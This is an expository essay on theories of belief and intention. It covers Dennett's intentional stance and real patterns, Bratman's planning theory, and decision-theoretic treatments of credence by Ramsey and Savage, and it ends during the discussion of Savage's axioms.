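# The Intentional Stance, Bratman's Theory of Intention, and Belief as a Formal Construct

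## What attributing a belief or an intention involves

People explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. A typical attribution is "She took the umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry." Philosophers disagree about what such a sentence commits the speaker to. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that anything whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent is a believer in the full sense. Decision theorists and logicians often assume less, treating a belief as a term in a model of an agent. The model may be a good one even if no separate item in the agent's head corresponds to that term. Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that an intention is a distinct state tied to planning, rather than a combination of beliefs and desires.

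Three questions about the umbrella sentence are easy to confuse: what evidence justifies it, what makes it true, and what we can predict from it.

A neighbour who sees a woman take an umbrella from the stand cannot conclude from that alone that she believes it will rain, because how a belief affects behaviour depends on what else the person believes and wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), which discusses this case, someone who believes it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep her dry and she minds getting wet. The same action can also come from a different belief, since she may expect sunshine and be returning the umbrella to a friend. The neighbour is therefore testing a combination of beliefs and desires, and other combinations would also explain the one action observed.

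Evidence that someone has a belief need not be what the belief consists in. Most parties to the debate accept that patterns of behaviour are such evidence. Dispositionalists go further and hold that having a belief is nothing more than having certain dispositions. On the simplest version of this view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* associates with the heyday of behaviourism, a complete list of a person's dispositions to observable behaviour would leave nothing to add about their belief. Opponents think the list would describe only symptoms of the belief. A man who has just been paralysed in an accident may believe that it will rain and do nothing about it. Both sides can agree that he has the belief and still disagree about what having it consists in.

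Philosophers also disagree about what "because" means here. Most philosophers of action now follow Donald Davidson and take it to mean that her belief and desire caused the action. An older tradition, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, held that such sentences make sense of an action or justify it without naming its cause.

The attribution also supports predictions about what she will do after she takes the umbrella. If she has that belief and that desire, she will probably open it when the first drops fall, and go back for another if it turns out to be broken. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, so an observer who knows this predicts that he will stay away. A third person who knows what the observer knows can predict that prediction. Predictions also depend on how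 strong the desires are. Someone who wants to lose weight but wants ice cream more will probably eat the ice cream, and a forecaster who knows only that both desires exist cannot tell which one the person will act on. The positions differ largely over whether predictive success is merely good evidence for an attribution or part of what makes it true.

### Propositional attitudes and the two senses of "intentional"

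Believing, wanting and intending are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false, or that someone can bring about. The standard way to report one has the form "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is the proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, whatever language it is in. If one person believes that it will rain, another hopes that it will and a third fears that it will, they have three different attitudes towards the same proposition. A person can believe that it will rain without thinking about rain at the time, and people go years without thinking about most of what they believe.

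Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. Suppose someone believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it doesn't rain, her belief was false and she made a mistake. If she gets soaked, her desire is unsatisfied, but she wasn't mistaken to have it.

Intending doesn't quite fit this scheme, because "I intend to go home" is hard to rephrase with a that-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) observes that "I intend that I will have got home" sounds as if it doesn't matter whether the speaker does anything about it. Some philosophers conclude that people always intend actions, never propositions; others think that the that-clause is basic. The phrase "or that someone can bring about" leaves room for both views.

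Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean the power of a mental state to be about something, or to represent it. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, with the image of a mind aimed at a target, and Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. Her belief about the rain has intentionality in this sense, and so do the brother's hope and the organiser's fear. Intending to do something is only one of many states that have it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out. Dennett's phrase "the intentional stance", his name for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent, uses the word in this broad sense, so an observer can take that stance towards a chess program without attributing any plans for the future to it. Bratman's theory is about intention in the narrower sense of intending to do something.

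Even the narrow sense of "intention" covers several uses. She may intend to visit the market tomorrow, carry the umbrella with the intention of staying dry, or pick it up intentionally rather than knock it over by accident. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply means different things in these uses, and much of the philosophy of intention is an attempt to explain what unites them.

### A virus or a style

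Dennett opens *True Believers* with a contrast between two views of belief that has shaped much of the later discussion. On the first, you either believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't, and if you do, that is ultimately a matter of your brain being in a particular physical state. Having a belief is then like having a virus. Observers can make good guesses from behaviour, but the fact is internal, and sufficiently advanced physiologists could overrule them. On the second view, having a belief is more like having style or talent. Nobody expects a scan to settle whether a man has style, and people say that the answer is a matter of interpretation and depends on what you are interested in.

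Dennett calls the view that having a belief is like having a virus "a variety of realism". Its most developed form today is representationalism, which holds that to have a belief is to have an inner state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. For Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, this state is something like a sentence in a language of thought, stored where reasoning and action can draw on it. Interpretationism, which likens having a belief to having style, holds that to have a belief is to be a system whose best interpretation assigns it that belief. Dennett and Davidson are its most prominent advocates, and for Dennett the best interpretation is the most predictive one.

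An imaginary case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how interpretationism and representationalism differ. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States, and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. His behaviour, and everything he would do in other circumstances, is normal by human standards, but nobody knows what is inside his head. An interpretationist can say at once that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist has to say that it depends on what is inside his head, though she may add that nothing could behave like that without inner representations of some kind. The interpretationist can agree, but she thinks that the pattern of actual and potential behaviour is fundamental, and that the representations matter only because they sustain it.

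The virus comparison combines the idea that there is a fact of the matter about what someone believes with the idea that this fact is located inside the believer. Dennett accepts the first idea but does not make the second part of what belief is, so the contrast is not between objective and subjective. He says that neither picture, stated so baldly, fairly represents any serious theorist, and he rejects the assumption that one has to choose between them. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that an observer can make out only by adopting a certain predictive strategy and can confirm only by checking how well the strategy works. He expected some version of the language-of-thought hypothesis to prove correct, but denied that it had to be.

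### Belief as a number in a model

So far she either believes that it will rain or does not. Decision theory replaces this with a credence, a degree of belief given as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is certainty that the proposition is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. The usual way of giving the number a meaning is through betting. Her credence in rain is 0.4 if 40 cents is the most she would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. (Some versions say "should" instead of "would", which turns a description of her into a standard for her.)

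A utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. Say that staying dry with her hands free is worth 10 to her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 8, and getting wet is worth 0.

| | Rain (credence 0.4) | No rain (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about:

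$$EU(A) = \sum_s c(s)\,u(A,s)$$

Here $c(s)$ is her credence that the weather is in state $s$, and $u(A,s)$ is the utility of doing $A$ in that state. Taking the umbrella scores $0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 8 = 8$. Leaving it scores $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 10 = 6$. An agent who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella, and with these utilities she would take it whenever her credence in rain is above 0.2.

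The neighbour's trouble with evidence can now be shown in numbers. Suppose that another woman hardly minds carrying things, so that "dry while carrying" is worth 9.5 to her, and that her credence in rain is only 0.1. Taking the umbrella scores 9.5 and leaving it scores 9, so she takes it too. The neighbour cannot tell from one choice whether a woman is worried about rain or hardly minds carrying an umbrella. Separating credence from utility requires many choices and assumptions about how those choices are related. Representation theorems state exactly which assumptions are sufficient.

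A high credence may not be the same thing as a belief. Many people find it natural to say that someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open. Yet the same person simply believes that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is much lower than 0.9999. If that description is right, belief is not just high credence, and it is an open question which of the two is more basic.

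If belief is a formal construct, "her credence in rain is 0.4" is a term in a model of the woman. The model is useful because it organises her choices, and the term need not correspond to a separate item inside her. "The formal-construct view" is a convenient label for several related positions, not the name of a single school. Some decision theorists treat a credence as a summary of dispositions to bet. Logicians often represent what a person believes as the set of possible worlds in which everything she believes is true. Theorists of measurement compare assigning credences to assigning numbers to lengths or temperatures.

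People who use these models also disagree about how real the modelled beliefs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a hard instrumentalism, on which beliefs do not exist but talk of them is useful, from a soft one, on which beliefs are about as real as the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator. The mathematics is compatible with both views, and a representationalist can also use the same table, regarding it as an idealised summary of states that really are in the woman's head.

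### Same beliefs and desires, different plans

The table doesn't mention intention, and the umbrella example may not seem to need it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes the temptation to reduce intention to desire and belief. When a man raises his arm to signal for a cab, his intention might seem to be just his desire for a cab and his belief that raising his arm is a way to get one, standing in the right relation to the movement of his arm. Davidson took roughly this view in 1963, but later saw that it leaves out intentions for the future. Someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and then there is no action yet for the desire and belief to be related to.

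The gap widens when the options tie. For example, two sisters, Ada and Bea, are both going into town on Saturday. They have the same utilities and the same credences about the weather and the traffic, and for each of them the bus and the tram both have an expected utility of 7. On Thursday Ada settles on the bus and Bea on the tram. Ada then looks up the bus timetable, arranges to meet a friend at the bus stop, and turns down an errand that would take her to the other side of town. Bea does none of this. A model containing only the credences and utilities they brought to the choice gives a tie for both sisters, so it cannot predict which stop each will go to. Bratman holds that creatures who plan routinely settle in advance on one of several equally attractive options, and this is one of his reasons for treating intentions as distinctive states of mind.

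The case is not conclusive. Once Ada has settled, she presumably believes that she will take the bus, and Bea does not believe this of herself, so their beliefs no longer match. Many philosophers think that intending to do something always involves believing that one will do it. The reduction of intentions to desire-belief pairs also still has defenders. Sinhababu (2013) argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* that it can meet the standard complaints. But Ada's new belief seems to result from her having settled, since on Wednesday she had no more reason to expect to take the bus than the tram.

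Bratman doubts that settling is just a strengthening of desire, in which Ada comes to want the bus more, because different standards apply to desires and intentions. He can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but he would be making a mistake if he *intended* to do both.

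## Dennett's view that a believer is a system the intentional stance predicts

The view grew out of the practical problem of what you need to know about something to predict what it will do next. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered someone playing chess against a computer and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, that she might use to predict its moves.

### The chess computer and the three stances

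A player who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the flow of energy through the circuits until the machine typed its reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many relevant physical variables for anyone to handle. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, where one obvious condition explains the failure, such as the machine being unplugged.

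From the design stance, she ignores the physics and assumes that each part will work as designed. If she knew the program, she could follow its instructions and work out the reply to any move, provided nothing broke. We make most predictions about household devices this way. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

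The player can still ask which move would be best. She assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and that they designed it well, so it will "choose" the most rational move. To find that move, she needs to know the rules, the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and what information it has, which may include her own weakness for certain exchanges. This is the intentional stance. It rarely singles out one move, but in a typical position only about half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and the player can concentrate on those.

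Each step away from the physics makes prediction easier but less reliable. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, and an intentional prediction fails then too, but also if the program has a flaw, such as a tendency to bring the queen out too early. When predictions from different stances conflict, the physical one takes precedence, if anyone can calculate it. A person can switch stances without contradicting herself, treating the computer as a rational opponent during the game and as hardware when she repairs it.

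### How an observer attributes beliefs and desires

In *True Believers* Dennett turned the chess player's strategy into a general procedure. Suppose a woman is standing in a railway station when a loudspeaker announces that her train will leave from platform 4. An observer who wants to predict what she will do starts by assuming that she is perfectly rational, meaning that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never believes a contradiction. The observer doesn't have to list the infinitely many consequences of her beliefs, because only those that bear on her present situation matter.

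Dennett had argued in 1971 that an observer can't predict what someone will do without something like this assumption, extravagant as it may look. If the woman believes that her train leaves from platform 4, and that she must be on platform 4 to catch it, the observer can't predict what she will do unless he assumes she puts the two beliefs together. Otherwise he can't rule out that she will do something utterly stupid.

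Next he works out what she believes. The basic rule is to attribute the beliefs she ought to have, which in practice are all the truths that are relevant to her interests and that her experience so far has made available to her. She has heard the announcement and wants to catch the train, so she believes that it leaves from platform 4. She could also have counted the lamps in the ceiling, but she doesn't care how many there are, so he doesn't attribute a belief about the number. The rule attributes slightly too much, since people forget even important things. Still, people are very reluctant to accept that someone exposed to the facts doesn't know them. For example, a man who watched somebody load a gun will have trouble convincing anyone that he didn't know it was loaded.

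The rule produces only true beliefs, so attributing a false one requires an account of how the error arose. If the woman wrongly believes that her train leaves from platform 6, something must have misled her. If a man in uniform told her so, she also believes, truly, that he told her, that he looked like a member of staff, and that he wasn't trying to deceive her. Hallucination, misperception or a failing memory could also have started the error, but in each case the false belief arises from true ones. Dennett concludes that believers mainly believe truths, and guesses that his rule would cover more than nine tenths of anyone's beliefs if there were an agreed way to count them. Even if we suppose that Democritus's physics was entirely false, he still had countless true beliefs about matters such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

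The observer attributes desires in the same way, beginning with those she ought to have. For people, these are desires for survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few other things that need no further explanation. He then adds desires for whatever she believes is a means to these things. If she is hungry and thinks the station café sells soup, she will probably want to go there. A desire that would harm her needs a special explanation, as a false belief does.

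Language lets people have much more specific desires. Nobody could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy to a creature that couldn't ask for them. But having to put a desire into words can also make it look more precise than it was. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and is asked how many he wants. He thinks something similar happens with beliefs, and that philosophers who focus on beliefs people have put into words too easily conclude that all beliefs are like sentences stored in the head.

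Once the observer has attributed beliefs and desires to the woman, he predicts that she will do what they make rational, which is to walk to platform 4. If she stays where she is, he first supposes that she didn't hear the announcement, or that she is waiting for a friend and cares more about that than about the train. He lowers his estimate of her rationality only if such adjustments fail. If someone's behaviour keeps defying his predictions, he may have to drop the strategy and look for regularities in that person's responses from the design stance.

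Dennett refused to set a limit on how much irrationality is compatible with having beliefs. He compared such a limit to a new rule of chess under which a game still counts as legal if it contains no more than, say, three illegal moves. Poor players may make three illegal moves a game without noticing, but they are still trying to play by the ordinary rules. In the same way, he thought, someone who contradicts himself falls short of the standard for belief, and there is no laxer standard that he meets.

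The procedure doesn't escape the neighbour's problem with the umbrella, since each attribution still depends on others. Even asking someone what he believes helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett answered in 1971 that natural selection breaks the circle in the long run, because it has designed creatures whose beliefs and desires generally suit their needs and surroundings. That is a strong claim, since natural selection favours true beliefs only so far as they help creatures reproduce. It is more convincing for beliefs about predators than for beliefs about physics, but the procedure relies most on beliefs about predators, food and shelter.

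### What the thesis says, and how it changed

In 1971 Dennett's definition of an intentional system required only that someone could explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that the chess computer really had beliefs, and he added that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of a person trying to predict it. The player could call what she attributed to it "beliefs", "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", and her predictions would be the same. He thought "information" was no safer a word than "belief". The chess computer has to possess its information in a way that guides its moves. An Arabian sheik who owns an encyclopaedia in English but can't read English doesn't possess its information in that sense, because he can't use it.

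Dennett's view had changed little by 1978. In a passage from his collection *Brainstorms* that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he says that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires.

In *True Believers* he gave up this reserve. He argues there that to believe that p is to be an intentional system for which p occurs as a belief in the most predictive interpretation. An intentional system's behaviour must be "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance, so one lucky prediction isn't enough to make something a believer.

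Brown (2021), in *Interpretative expressivism*, distinguishes the intentional stance as an account of how we find out what others believe from Dennett's further claim about what believing is. Dennett needs this further claim, which is that having beliefs consists in nothing more than being successfully predicted by the stance.

Dennett made the change partly because he no longer wanted belief to depend on the observer. If the chess computer were a believer only for people who couldn't follow its program, it would stop being one for an engineer who could. Dennett called this result intolerable. He now distinguished an observer's decision to take the stance from how well the stance would work if someone took it, which doesn't depend on that decision. Even if a player refuses to treat the computer as an opponent, the stance would still work for predicting its moves.

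Dennett called this view a "milder sort of realism". When people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, the strategy does not clearly settle what they believe. Dennett holds that there may then be no fact about exactly what they believe, although the strategy's failure and the reasons for it are objective facts. A stronger realist would say that they have some definite set of beliefs that the strategy cannot detect. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations might work about equally well, but thinks this hardly ever matters in practice with human beings.

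### The lectern and the Martian

If prediction is the test, it seems far too easy to pass. Dennett pointed out in a lecture that the lectern in front of him could be treated as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. By this test the lectern would be an intentional system, and so would anything else.

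Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance adds nothing to what we could already predict. Everyone knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and he invented beliefs and desires to fit that. The chess player, however, doesn't know what the computer will do and often has no other practical way to find out.

But this appears to make belief depend on ignorance again. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting anything, and a good enough physicist might not need to think of people that way either. Dennett develops an objection by Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that people were as simple to them as thermostats are to us. They predict the Dow Jones index's closing figure days in advance by calculating the motions of particles, without attributing beliefs to anyone. Are people believers only from the point of view of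 observers who can't make such predictions from physics?

Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he or another broker could have placed the same order with different movements and different words, and the market would have gone on in the same way. If the Martians don't see that these physical events are interchangeable, they miss a real pattern. Dennett compares them to someone who doesn't realise that many different devices can serve as spark plugs in an engine.

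The Martian has predicted the position of every particle, and perhaps he could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers differently. Even with a long list of cases that came out alike, he would still lack the simple description of what they have in common, which is that each is an order for 500 shares. Dennett's argument requires this similarity to exist whether or not the Martian has a word for it, and the example makes that plausible. It is harder to show that the similarity deserves the name "belief". A representationalist could accept everything in the story and still think that the pattern is a sign of beliefs inside people's heads.

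A second example shows how useful the pattern is for prediction. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, and an Earthling and a Martian hear her side of the conversation. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate many details, such as how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and avoid a collision, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

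Dennett admits a flaw in the story. If the Martian competes with the Earthling, he is treating the Earthling as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. The Martian might avoid this by including the Earthling in his physics and predicting the sounds he makes. But then he would have to explain how a lump of matter with no information about the road could produce a true sentence about the car. The Martian also can't avoid the concept of belief entirely, because a creature that observes and makes predictions has to think of itself as having beliefs.

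### What a thermostat's states are about

Dennett is willing to treat a thermostat as having perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He is partly joking, and he immediately points out that this attributes too much, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control unit could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to one. Its internal organisation supports no more than something like "the A is too F" and a rule for doing K when that is so, and its state concerns a particular boiler only because someone has connected it to that boiler.

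Suppose engineers then improve the device. They add an eye that can recognise people huddled together and shivering, and an ear to hear people say how cold they are. They give it enough knowledge of geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. If someone connected this device to a train, it would no longer work, and many of its states would make no sense there. Each addition reduces the number of situations in which the whole system could work, and so narrows what its states can be about.

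Dennett borrows a more formal description of this from logic. The simple thermostat's internal states are like a few formulas with uninterpreted symbols, which come out true under a huge number of interpretations. Adding formulas and connections between them rules interpretations out. In a rich enough system, only one remains for practical purposes, but others are always possible in principle. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth shows why. It is a planet exactly like ours except that the stuff people call water has a different chemical composition. Someone moved there overnight would notice nothing, just as the simple thermostat can't tell a room from a water tank, although a human being would notice almost any other change.

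The example also answers the complaint that the thesis ignores what is inside a believer. An eye that can recognise many kinds of things needs far more complicated machinery than a temperature sensor, so a system can't pass the behavioural test in a rich environment unless it has suitable internal structure. (Critics reply that lookup tables and puppets can behave correctly even though their insides seem wrong.) Dennett calls some of this machinery representations, but he reverses the usual order of explanation. In his view, an internal state represents something because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system.

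Dennett concludes that there is no point between the thermostat and us at which real belief begins. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests that Dennett could have drawn a line by attributing beliefs and desires only where doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The stockbroker's possible orders pass this test because they differ in almost every physical respect. A simple thermostat seems to fail it because much the same thing happens in its mechanism each time it turns the boiler on. Bennett's test keeps what is best in the Martian argument and would spare Dennett the awkwardness of saying that a thermostat has beliefs, but Dennett would have to accept that being predictable from the intentional stance is not quite enough to make something a believer.

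### Bar codes with exceptions

The Martian argument depends on the claim that some patterns are really there. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to explain what that means, starting with six pictures labelled A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed every row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which gives five black bars. It then reversed some of the dots at random: 1 per cent in D, 10 per cent in B, 25 per cent in A and C, 33 per cent in E and 50 per cent in F. The bars in D are almost perfect. F looks like random noise, and it is, because half its dots were reversed.

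Someone can send any such picture to a friend by reporting the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, one per dot. Dennett takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin the idea that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. For Dennett, a pattern is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The description can include exceptions to the pattern, as long as it is still shorter than the listing.

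Some arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose that it takes 50 bits to state the rule for the bars and 10 bits to state how many dots break it. Ten bits are also enough to identify any one of 900 dots. Picture D has 9 exceptions, so the description costs 50 + 10 + 90 = 150 bits, a sixth of the full listing. Picture B has 90, and now the same method costs 960 bits, which is worse than listing every dot, although anyone can see the bars. The trouble lies in the method of listing exceptions. It is cheaper to number all the possible sets of 90 dots in advance and send only the number of the right set. With $k$ exceptions the total cost is then

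$$L(k) = 50 + 10 + \log_2 \binom{900}{k}$$

where the last term is the number of bits needed to pick out one set of $k$ dots from all the possible ones.

| Picture | Dots reversed | Length in bits | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | about 130 | 770 |
| B | 90 | about 478 | 422 |
| A and C | 225 | about 785 | 115 |
| E | 297 | about 878 | 22 |
| F | 450 | about 955 | none |

So the bars in A are real even though a quarter of the dots break the rule, and those in F are not, even though the same program produced them. E only just passes, and would fail if the rule took 80 bits to state instead of 50. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because Dennett treats each picture as a small part of a much larger body of data. With ten pictures as noisy as E, the sender states the rule only once and saves about 700 bits.

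If the sender and the friend have agreed to call this picture "F", a single letter is enough to send it, but a general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and those names would average 900 bits, or very nearly. Similarly, "It stays where it is" already describes everything the lectern does, so adding a belief about the centre of the civilised world only makes the description longer.

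For many purposes the exceptions don't matter, and A and C count as the same pattern because both are bars with 25 per cent noise. Someone who bets a dollar at even odds on the colour of each dot in A, always following the rule, will still be right three times out of four and win 50 cents a dot on average. Dennett thinks attributing beliefs is similar, because people are not perfectly rational but someone who bets on their being rational will do much better than chance. He adds that other creatures might easily see patterns that we miss, and that we would miss the bars if someone showed us the same data as a string of letters and digits.

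### Chess in the Game of Life

Rows of dots do not do anything, so Dennett turned to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of squares, each of which is on or off. One rule determines what happens at each time step. A square with exactly three neighbours on, counting diagonals, will be on at the next step. A square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is. Every other square will be off.

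If three squares in a horizontal row are on and everything around them is off, the middle one has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end square has only one, so it goes off. The squares directly above and below the middle each have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again.

Anyone can predict this world perfectly by applying the rule, so the Martian's physics is available to everybody. Yet people who play with it soon start talking about patterns of squares. One pattern of five squares, the glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, it will be 100 squares further across and 100 further down after 400 steps, and you can work this out without applying the rule to a single square. Another pattern, an eater, can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Gliders move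 even though no square does, and predictions about them are quick but slightly risky, because stray debris can break a glider up.

Mathematicians have shown that such parts could in principle form a universal computer, a machine that can carry out any computation. It could therefore play chess. One estimate is that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about 10 trillion squares, which would stretch three kilometres on a screen with squares a millimetre wide. An observer who knew that the pattern was a chess-playing computer could ignore the squares, work out the best move for white, and predict which stream of gliders would signal it. She might be wrong, since the program may play badly, but she would need only a moment's thought about chess instead of calculations about trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps.

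The example is stronger than the story about the Martians because the physics of this world is simple and completely known, so nobody can suggest that the chess pattern is just a stand-in for undiscovered physical facts. Dennett thinks our own case is similar. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, though no one will ever do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

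### How mild the realism is

Dennett places himself in the middle of a range of views. At one end, Fodor thinks beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from a similar pattern in the brain. Davidson is also more of a realist than Dennett, but agrees with him that the pattern in behaviour is enough for beliefs to be real. At the other end, Richard Rorty thinks the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation, and Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether.

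Against Fodor, Dennett shows that the same kind of bars can come from a very different process. He begins with black dots scattered more thickly around five points in each row, with no sharp edges. A program then repeatedly picks a strip three dots high at random and gives all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars gradually appear, although the program has no rule for drawing them. In the same way, people's beliefs may seem sharply defined because they express them in separate words, whatever goes on in their brains. The example proves only that a neat pattern need not have a neat cause. But in *True Believers* Dennett had given a reason to expect something like a language in the brain, because a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited range of situations and nobody had thought of another system of representation that could do that.

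Dennett replies to Rorty that people make successful predictions by attributing beliefs, but not by consulting horoscopes. Astrologers also see an elaborate pattern in human affairs, and people have got rich by selling it to others, but nobody has got rich by betting on it. Dennett also thinks that the patterns people describe by attributing beliefs have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, and the beliefs it gives passers-by explain this better than the colour of its lettering does.

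Dennett declined to say whether his view was realism about belief or treated belief as just a useful way of talking, and said that it was clearer than either label. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far he is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really present, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. This closes a gap in the chess example. To read chess moves off the grid, an observer needs a scheme that matches gliders to moves. If the scheme were as long as a record of the whole game, she could find the game in any sufficiently large pile of squares, because the game would come from her scheme rather than from the grid.

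## Belief as a term in a formal model

Dennett's observer needs only a rough idea of a traveller's beliefs to predict that she will walk to platform 4. Decision theorists want a number for how strongly she holds each belief, and they try to infer it from the choices she makes or would make. The formal-construct view also has versions in logic and measurement theory.

### Recovering a credence from two bets

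Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out the basic method in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He took the strength of a belief to be the extent to which we are prepared to act on it, and bets are a simple test of that. But a bet on rain shows how strongly a woman expects rain only if we know how much she wants the prize. Ramsey proposed measuring her desires first, using something she doesn't care about in itself.

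We can use a coin toss to measure how much an agent values different prizes. Suppose she doesn't care how the coin lands, and would just as soon win a radio on heads as on tails. If she maximises expected utility, her credence in heads must be 0.5. Suppose she also ranks six prizes, from an empty box up to the radio. If she is indifferent between getting one prize for certain and tossing the coin for the prizes just above and just below it, then its value to her is halfway between theirs. If this is true of all four middle prizes, the six are equally spaced in value and we can number them from 0 to 5. The empty box is then worth 0, a book two steps up is worth 2, and the radio is worth 5.

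Next we offer her a choice between two bets:

- the radio if it rains tomorrow, and the empty box if it doesn't;
- the radio if the coin lands heads, and the book if it lands tails.

The coin bet is worth $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3.5$ to her. If her credence in rain is $c$, the rain bet is worth $5c$. If she is indifferent between the two bets, then $5c = 3.5$, so $c = 0.7$. We can therefore work out her credence without asking her how likely she thinks rain is.

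Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, calls the general rule the betting formula:

$$c(p) = \frac{U(\text{bet on } p) - U(\text{losing prize})}{U(\text{winning prize}) - U(\text{losing prize})}$$

Her credence is the bet's position on a scale from the losing prize to the winning one. Here the bet is 3.5 steps up a 5-step scale, so her credence is 0.7.

The method assumes that the prizes are worth the same to her whatever the weather. Suppose instead that she would be stuck indoors on a wet day, so every prize would be worth 1.4 times its number if it rained and 0.6 times its number if it didn't. If her credence in rain is 0.5, the radio is worth 7 to her in the rain and 3 otherwise, which averages 5. The coin bet is still worth 3.5, and so is the rain bet, because $0.5 \times 7 = 3.5$. She would make the same choices, and we would wrongly conclude that her credence was 0.7.

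### The axioms of Savage and Jeffrey

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, did without the coin. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he began with a person's preferences between acts, where an act is anything that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, assigns "dry but encumbered" to every state. Put informally, his main axioms are these:

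- She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive: if she likes one act at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, it doesn't matter to her choice between them what that shared outcome is. This is the independence axiom.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she does so whichever state she is in.
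- If she would rather bet on rain than on snow for one prize, she would rather bet on rain for any prize worth having.
- There is at least one outcome that she prefers to another.
- If she prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any single part would not reverse her preference.

Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, and a technical one for acts with infinitely many outcomes, they fit exactly one probability function $p$ and a utility function $u$ that is fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit. This means she prefers one act to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility, calculated from $p$ and $u$. (The last axiom in the list requires infinitely many states, so the expected utility is strictly an integral, not a sum.) This representation theorem derives a probability for every event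 from her preferences alone, including events that nobody has offered her a bet on.

This approach requires the agent to have preferences about some very odd acts. An act can assign any outcome to any state, so one act leaves her soaked by rain on a day when it doesn't rain. Elliott describes both this requirement and the requirement for infinitely many states as widely criticised.

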